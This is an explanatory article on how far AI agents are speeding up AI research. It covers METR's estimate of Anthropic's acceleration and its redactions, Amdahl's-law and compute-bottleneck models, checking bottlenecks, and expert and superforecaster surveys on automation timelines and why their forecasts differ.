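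METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the models have improved 1.9 times as fast as they did on average between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

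Unreleased models make a large difference to this estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and the pace is otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

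The multiple fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case Anthropic's trend may be the better guide.

A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can evidently have about as large an effect as the one METR measured at Anthropic. The 2024 acceleration also means that progress was already fast in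 METR's starting period.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, according to Globaia, but it thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18, so AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation with the lower multiple of 1.4 gives a speed-up of 1.3.

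This speedup came mostly from AI assisting people. Globaia summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic see "signs of life". A lab can therefore progress much faster while people still direct most of its work.

METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks because the benchmarks behind the index contain only such tasks. If models became twice as good at these tasks but only slightly better at choosing a research question, the index would still show rapid progress.

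### The evidence that Anthropic kept private

METR saw data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, Anthropic's own analyses of AI's speed-up, and forecasts for a future model, as well as benchmark scores. It lists this evidence in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public, and let METR say whether its findings depended on what was removed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Mowshowitz notes included an analysis of possible bottlenecks. The company told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table describing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't.

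Because of the redactions, outsiders can see the conclusion but only part of the reasoning behind it. The benchmark trend is public, so they can debate whether 1.9 or 1.4 is the better estimate. They have much less evidence for judging the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because they would need to know what else changed inside the company.

An earlier report shows how much difference private information can make. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure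 exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Publishing the evidence Anthropic redacted from the November assessment might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain about it.

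## If agents do the engineering, how much faster does research go?

AI researchers spend a large part of their week on engineering, which they expect agents to take over first. Even if agents did it ten times as fast, research as a whole would speed up by much less, because people would still have to choose the questions and interpret the results, and training runs would still need chips.

Suppose a share *a* of the work becomes *s* times faster. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − *a* for the unchanged part and *a*/*s* for the rest, so

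speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. One of Owen's interviewees thought an agent could automate 60% of the job. If it did that 60% ten times as fast, a ten-week project would take 4.6 weeks, a speed-up of 2.2 times. Even if the agent did its share instantly, the other 4 weeks of work would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5 times. If the agent could do 90% of the job ten times as fast, the speed-up would be 5.3 times.

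Agents that can do more kinds of task help more than agents that do the same tasks faster. With 60% of the work automated, speeding up that work a hundredfold instead of tenfold raises the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to 2.5 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects in a model of AI research where better technology gets more AI labour out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

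### Why the share changes

The formula assumes that every project keeps the same mix of engineering and other work, but people do more of a task when it takes less time. A researcher who used to spend a week deciding which of five sparse-attention designs to try can have an agent build all five. The extra code replaces some of her thinking, so she speeds up by more than the formula predicts. If code can't replace any thinking, she spends the hours she saves on analysis, and engineering falls from 60% of her time to 13%.

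Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Complements are like left and right shoes, where more of one adds little without more of the other.

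### Adding compute

A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. The usual one for this question keeps the elasticity constant. With *L* for research labour, *K* for compute and *w* for the weight of labour,

output = [*w* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *K*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, this formula becomes *L*^*w* × *K*^(1 − *w*). With equal weights, ten times the labour and the same compute give √10, or about 3.2, times the output. If the elasticity σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. If research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, the extra labour adds no output.

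Fixed proportions limit the speedup much more here than in the first calculation. A researcher who saves time on code can spend it on analysis, which is how the 60% example still reached 2.2, but she can't turn that time into more chips.

Agents also need chips to run, and the compute they use isn't available for experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents and similar internal tools had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

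### A company with 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine an extreme case in which 30 AI copies with the same skills replace each employee, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour and enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

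The researchers thought progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. They also estimated how much sooner they would have finished a major project of their own, and how much faster experiments would go without bugs.

| Researcher | Own past project | Overall progress | Experiments without bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | Ten years' worth in 4 or 5 | 30% faster |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | Five years' worth in 18 months | 1.5 to 2 times |
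| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | Sixty years' worth in 3 | 2 to 5 times |
| 4 | 10 times | Ten years' worth in 3 or 4 | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | No estimate | Ten years' worth in 1 or 2 | 5% faster |

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments at their company already had to wait for chips. They disagreed about how much more a company could learn from the same compute. One thought that perfect experiment design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Others expected large gains because a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and better planning would find more of them. Estimates of the gain from allocating people and chips better ranged from 5% to a factor of 100.

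The fifth researcher expected only small gains from each improvement the interviewers suggested, yet thought overall progress would be 5 to 10 times as fast. That estimate must be based mostly on something else, such as new ideas.

In the production function, a small disagreement about the elasticity is enough to produce such a range. With equal weights, multiplying labour by 900 multiplies output by 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 20 at 0.93. Multiplying labour by only ten multiplies output by 1.8 and 3.0 at the same two elasticities. People who disagree enormously about full automation can therefore make similar predictions for the next few years, and the results of those years may not show who is right.

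Forethought's interviewers found the five through their own contacts and think the sample best represents researchers who expect fast progress. Those researchers may still disagree with sceptics more about when full automation will come than about how far compute would limit it.

### Two opposite estimates from one dataset

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies used far more compute per employee, as would be expected if the two are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

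Whitfill and Wu then changed what they counted as an input. Researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the newest models, which kept growing. So they divided each company's research compute by the compute it used for training, which gives the number of near-full-size experiments it could run. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, but the companies still shifted spending towards compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the more expensive input. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions.

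With equal weights, ten times the labour would give 4.6 times the output at an elasticity of 2.58 and no increase at an elasticity of zero. Which estimate is closer depends largely on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Tests of optimizers and training data suggest that they often can't reliably. But if every useful experiment had to be nearly full size, research on small models would be almost worthless, and companies clearly don't believe that. The true elasticity probably lies between the two estimates.

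The data can't narrow it down much further. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would cancel out, but a ratio that changed over time would distort both results, especially the second. The first is also sensitive to how one calculates the price of compute. Another method gave 0.89, just within the range for complements.

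Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest ways to get better ones. A company could assign its teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### From eight times the code to faster research

Kwa (2026) starts instead from the eightfold rise in code merged per Anthropic contributor. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half of their time coding, that agents help with nothing else, and that a new line of code is equivalent to an old one. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output per person. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with the argument.

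This result barely changes with the elasticity, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

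If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding as coding gets faster. Only an enormous speed-up could then explain an eightfold increase in code, and it would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough to explain the increase. If code and other work are needed in fixed proportions, no speed-up can explain it, because even instant coding would at most double the time for other work, and so at most double the amount of code needed.

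The assumed share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters much more. If it was 30%, the same calculation gives 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3. Kwa is very uncertain about this share. Assuming that agents help less with high-stakes code lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa settles on about 2.5.

The main objection is that the new code is worth less than the old. If the new code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, which is the central estimate from METR's first trial, Kwa gets a speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Some of the new code may also have little value, like a program at METR that drew a diagram of how a project's tasks depended on each other. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

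Kwa thinks these problems would have to be very large to bring the speed-up below 2, but moderate ones can combine to do so. If the code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what is left after trimming the excess is worthless, useful code has grown 2.7 times and output per researcher 1.6 times. The reasoning about time also has a gap. Kwa infers that code is valuable from the fact that researchers keep producing it, but acknowledges that they may also produce it because working with agents is fun.

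Making researchers faster speeds up research as a whole by a smaller factor, because research also depends on compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. By this rule, Kwa's 2.5-fold speed-up for researchers makes research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast, and the sceptical figure of 1.6 makes it 1.3 times as fast. Researchers would have to be 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace.

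METR's later figures for Anthropic don't settle the argument. Its preferred estimate implies a speed-up of 1.6, close to Kwa's result, but its lower estimate implies 1.3, consistent with the sceptics' view.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Faster research produces better models, which may speed up research again. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this loop has to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their rough calibration, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

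To estimate the actual figure, they took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview and spread it evenly over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives a compound gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Using Kwa's figure of 2.5 instead gives 6% per point.

These are averages since early 2025, and the effect has probably grown, because the first of those models hardly helped researchers. The average could therefore stay below 15% for some time after the latest models have passed it. The 15% threshold also assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency grew at the same rate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates that progress in three areas of AI research grew 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast as research effort, which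 would lower the threshold to between 8% and 13%. But its review of the evidence also suggests that limited compute would stop a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

### Would automation triple the pace?

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute about the link between capable agents and faster progress. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments but generally no special knowledge of AI.

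Survey respondents estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts a better algorithm as if it were extra chips. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

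| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate but left the experts' almost unchanged. Perhaps the experts already expected AI to reach that level, or perhaps they doubted that doing projects well would be enough. They responded more to another condition, in which a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. Given that, they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

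Both groups thought they would learn little from better scores on METR's day-long RE-Bench problems. Many already expected agents to pass the human level by 2027. One participant pointed out that the benchmark captured little of the novelty and open-ended planning in real research, and another said developers would end up training models for the test. Both groups also agreed that the supply of chips was unlikely to grow much faster, and that the most likely source of acceleration was work on models after their main training.

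If the growth in chips doesn't speed up, any faster progress has to come from algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown about 4.5 times a year and that better algorithms have added a factor of 3, for combined growth of 13.5 times a year. Tripling that pace means growth of 13.5³, or about 2,460 times a year. With compute still contributing 4.5, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 547, which would take 5.7 years at their past rate. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers would have to be about 24 times as productive to achieve that in one year.

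Even so, the forecasts now look low. In 2024, scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a further speedup of 1.4 to 1.9 times since October 2025. Together, these would make progress 2.7 to 3.6 times as fast as it was before 2024. But the index is a rough guide to effective compute, and the faster pace would have to last for two years to count. The first speedup also came largely from reasoning models and new training methods, so a threefold acceleration could happen without agents replacing researchers.

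The pilot had eight participants, too few to show what experts in general believe. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, and on several questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### When results come faster than anyone can check them

None of the speed-ups so far includes the time people spend checking what agents produce. Let *v* be the time a check takes, as a fraction of the time a person would need to do the work. The formula becomes

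speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s* + *a* × *v*)

In the invented sparse-attention example, the researcher would need 16 hours to write the prototype and 4 to check the agent's version, so *v* is 0.25. The table leaves out repairs and assumes that agents work ten times as fast as people.

| Share of work done by agents | Speed-up without checks | Speed-up with checks | Share of remaining time spent on checks |
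|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 25% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.4 | 54% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 2.8 | 69% |

As agents do more of the work, checking takes up a larger share of the remaining time. When agents do 60% of the work, a researcher would gain most by automating more of the rest. At 90%, faster checks would help her more than faster agents. A program that cut checking time to a tenth would raise her speed-up from 2.4 to 4.7, whereas agents that worked instantly would raise it only to 3.1.

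A team that adds agents without adding people to check their work soon builds up a backlog. If agents finish 40 experiments a week and the team can verify 10, adding more agents will only make the backlog grow faster.

Having agents check each other's work would remove the human bottleneck where a program or a proof can show whether the work is correct. Checking a noisy experiment may take another 16 training runs per version, so the delay would come from a shortage of chips instead of people. One of Forethought's interviewees also worried that the copies would "create more work for each other" by reviewing one another's code, as happens in companies that hire too many engineers. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell on how the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results may hold back millions of virtual researchers.

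Research should also speed up first where checking results takes few resources. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in making models run efficiently than in designing new architectures, because testing whether a new architecture is better takes far more resources. They warn that this could produce a burst of growth that later stalls. Suppose a system has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and agents can improve only one. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that part can make the system more than twice as efficient.

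Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is good evidence against an immediate stall but weaker evidence about later years, because the part of research that agents can't improve doesn't hold progress back much until the easy gains run out.

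## Why do informed forecasters give such different dates?

A date for automated AI research combines at least six judgements, and most published forecasts give only the date. The forecaster has to decide what counts as automation, when agents will be able to do the tasks, how reliable they need to be, how much of their work people will have to check, how soon companies will hand the work over, and whether a shortage of something else, such as chips, will slow automation. Benchmarks mostly measure what agents can do, and forecasters who agree about that can still give dates years apart because they disagree about the other judgements.

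### Two forecasters who agree about the trend

Suppose Anna and Ben both forecast when agents will do most of the month-long ML projects at leading AI companies. They accept the same figures for the agents' ability, a 50% time horizon of 40 hours in October 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months, so both expect a month-long horizon around the end of May 2027.

Anna counts a project as automated if an agent does the work and a person approves the result. She thinks a 50% success rate is enough, since the company can make several attempts and keep a good one. Ben counts only projects that go ahead without approval, so he requires 80% success. That takes another 3.4 doublings of agents' horizon if the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is as large as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. He also believes the horizon is only a quarter as long for research that no program can score, which adds two doublings.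 He expects companies to reorganise slowly and to run short of chips for the agents' experiments.

| Assumption | Anna adds | Ben adds | Anna's date | Ben's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach a month-long horizon at 50% success | 7.5 months | 7.5 months | End of May 2027 | End of May 2027 |
| Automation requires 80% success | Nothing | 12 months | End of May 2027 | June 2028 |
| Agents do worse on work that is hard to check | Nothing | 7 months | End of May 2027 | January 2029 |
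| Companies need time to adopt them | 3 months | 12 months | End of August 2027 | January 2030 |
| Chips run short | Nothing | 12 months | End of August 2027 | January 2031 |

Anna's and Ben's dates are almost three and a half years apart. If horizons doubled only every seven months, the same beliefs would put their dates nearly five years apart, because Ben's extra doublings would take longer. Faster progress therefore narrows the gap caused by disagreements about reliability and checkability, but not the gap caused by disagreements about delays that people estimate in years, such as reorganising a company.

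Small differences also compound when forecasters multiply probabilities. Suppose five conditions must all hold by 2030. Someone who gives each a 95% chance and treats them as independent arrives at 77%, while someone who gives each 80% arrives at 33%. Assuming independence exaggerates the difference, since one advance can help with several conditions. For example, a more capable agent usually also needs less checking.

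*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* by Benjamin Todd describes a disagreement in spring 2026 about how much Claude Mythos Preview was already helping Anthropic's researchers. They reported that it made them four times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true figure at about 1.6. Because research also needs compute, Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. Under the default assumptions of the AI Futures team's forecasting model, a takeoff would then be about two years away. If Anthropic's researchers were right, Todd thinks it could come much sooner.

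Economists show a similar pattern. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' disagreement about those effects came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how fast they thought AI would improve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary (2026), economists gave a 61% chance that AI in 2030 could at least run semi-autonomous laboratories and complete five-day coding tasks, while AI experts gave 62% and superforecasters 55%. Economists who expected slow effects pointed to the decades electrification took to raise productivity, and to shortages of chips and energy.

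This evidence applies only partly to AI research. A company that builds a model can use it in its own research before anyone else has it, so adoption should take much less time there than in the wider economy.

### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people new questions each month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as much-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff from leading AI companies and other industry professionals, and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament.

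On many questions, panellists give a low, a middle and a high estimate, which reveals how unsure each person is as well as how far apart they are. The standard way to separate the two is

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts

Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation and experts' own uncertainty for 49%. An even split would arise if half of a panel expected an event in 2028, half expected it in 2036, and each forecast had a standard deviation of four years. Each source would then contribute a variance of 16, giving the pooled forecast a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7 years. If the panellists all expected the event in 2032 but were each as uncertain as before, the standard deviation would fall to four years, about 70% of its earlier value.

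The 51% figure comes from questions in the panel's first three waves, which included electricity use and drug discovery, so it may not hold for AI research. Across those waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers differed little from one another as groups, and rarely by a statistically significant amount. Most of the disagreement is therefore between people in the same line of work. Experts expected slightly more progress than superforecasters and considerably more than the public, but far less than the heads of AI companies, who have predicted human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029.

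### What the panel expected of software and AI research

Wave 4 ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and dealt with AI research directly. Forecasters predicted what share of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the best model would solve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

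Other questions covered adoption and compute. The median expert expected recent graduates and other beginners to make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert also expected large data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, up from 36 in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 86. Panellists who gave similar forecasts often had opposite reasons. Some thought the building boom was a bubble, while others expected agents to bring in enormous revenue.

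The panel answered questions about software again in wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
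| Year in which most panellists agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |

The experts' first two answers are hard to reconcile. When the survey began, the record was 1.5 hours, so reaching 3.4 hours meant 1.2 doublings in about eight months. Going from 3.4 to eight hours requires another 1.2 doublings, which would take less than nine months even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The experts expected it to take three to four years, and superforecasters expected one to two. Perhaps many experts expected the trend to break after 2026, or perhaps they answered each question without comparing it with the other.

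The AGI question sets a much higher standard. A commercial system has to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates also assume that the panel agrees on AGI before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so a 50% chance by 2050 under this assumption implies roughly a 40% chance overall.

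When a question asks what panellists will say, the share of votes a forecaster expects isn't the probability of the outcome. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute made an error of this kind in presenting an earlier question, and after readers pointed it out, corrected its report and the forum version of *Introducing LEAP*. Waves 9 and 10 dealt with AI's risks and benefits, as the institute says in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, so they don't update the software forecasts.

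### How the forecasts turned out

Soon after wave 4 closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems, reaching the experts' forecast for 2030 about five years early. A reader objected in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post that the score came from only 15 problems. Four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that none of those four had solved.

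The objection is a fair warning about the size of the jump. With five successes out of 15, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 12% to 62%. But the panellists were forecasting the best score itself, and 33% is well above 14% whether or not luck contributed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

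Todd, who is also a LEAP panellist, scored 18 months of forecasts from several groups, including his own.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached by May 2026 |
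| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario describing an unusually fast takeoff, was also among the more accurate forecasts. Events moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

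The misses were largest in mathematics. Todd cites the December 2024 edition of the survey of AI researchers, which has now been published. The median respondent among more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

These errors aren't independent, so the record is weaker evidence than the length of the list suggests. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that his own forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. Someone who misjudged the pace would miss on almost every benchmark. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will also look accurate during 18 months of it. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he may have looked more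 readily for forecasts that had been too cautious.

Other scorings are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results for 2025. The forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They were forecasting at most about a year ahead, so their forecasts had less time to go wrong than forecasts for 2030.

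People who work closely with the evidence still make such errors. On 14 January, Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts for 2026. The following month, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that the software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

### Whether benchmark accuracy carries over

A good record on benchmarks is evidence that a forecaster can judge what agents will be able to do, but weaker evidence that they can judge adoption or bottlenecks. Todd predicted much slower progress on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro than occurred, but he may have been too optimistic about revenue, since he expected leading AI companies to reach a yearly rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who had predicted the benchmark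 scores perfectly would have got this wrong if they had assumed that the economy would change just as fast.

Forecasts of how much AI speeds up research are even harder to score. In a comment at Second Thoughts, a member of the *AI 2027* team says the group can't observe this speed-up directly and has to make an educated guess. The team has also revised its estimate of the speed-up as of April 2025, when the scenario begins. Its measured accuracy therefore changed partly because of this revision, which added no information about what happened afterwards.

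LEAP could provide a better test because the same people forecast benchmarks, hiring and economic effects. Researchers could check whether the panellists who forecast LiveCodeBench Pro results most accurately also did better on adoption. One accurate forecast could be luck, so the test would need each person's forecasts on many questions, and some of the adoption questions won't have answers until 2030 or later.

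### Which causes fit the evidence

A cause can explain disagreement only if forecasters differ about it. If they all allowed equally for the time needed to check agents' research, that time would explain none of the spread, however long it was. But Anna and Ben differ about it in the invented example, and the AI researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 differed about how far checks would cancel the gains from agents.

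Forecasters disagree even about work that is easy to check, which suggests that checkability isn't the main cause of their disagreement. Proofs are about as easy to check as any work, yet a quarter of LEAP's experts gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. Superforecasters also disagreed about hard programming problems. Difficulty in checking results probably widens the disagreement about open-ended research, but forecasters would disagree a great deal even if all work were easy to check.

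Private knowledge is a more plausible explanation for the gap between AI companies and outsiders. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose when it included unreleased models, and outsiders still can't see much of the evidence behind its conclusion about AI's contribution. But private knowledge can't explain most of the disagreement within LEAP, where industry staff gave much the same forecasts as other experts. That comparison may hide a difference, since only some of the panel's industry members are likely to have access to unreleased models. Even so, the medians of experts and superforecasters were two years apart on the time horizon questions in wave 8, which were about a public benchmark with a public trend.

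People who work with agents every day can also draw on their own experience. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remember earlier arguments against rapid progress that "just turned out to be false". A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the automation of AI research. But daily use can easily mislead people, as it did the developers in METR's first trial. METR's own staff are more cautious than other technical workers about how much AI helps them. Forecasts seem to depend at least as much on how people interpret their experience as on how much of it they have.

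If commercial interest biases forecasts, company leaders should name dates that are too early. In Todd's scoring they did, but only slightly, and everyone else's dates were too late by a larger margin. Academics have incentives too, and one researcher told Field and colleagues that people at universities fear losing funding if they discuss such scenarios. A professor from China said that companies there mainly want to make money from applications, and that people in China think an intelligence explosion is years away or impossible. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a commercial interest in AI doesn't by itself make people expect rapid automation.

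Surveys differ from one another partly because of who responds and how the questions are worded. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues invited, for example, didn't take part. Selection of respondents is a poor explanation for disagreement within a single survey, where the same group answers the same question at the same time. Affiliation doesn't settle people's views either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites tentative extrapolations in which agents automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and says that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously". Its signatories include a senior researcher from OpenAI, a co-founder of Anthropic and several university professors. Because they chose to sign it, the paper doesn't show how common the view is.

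### Why the same data leave experts apart

The remaining explanation is that forecasters have different theories of how research progresses. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed how far automation would go. Those with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, and the other expected progress to level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they pictured research differently.

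Toner and colleagues describe four such pictures. In an *explosion*, agents take over more and more of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next. In a *fizzle*, agents also take over more of the work, but the extra research brings too little improvement to keep the process going. In an *Amdahl's law* world, agents speed up some tasks, but the tasks they can't do limit overall progress. In an *expanding pie*, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so people remain central however much agents take over.

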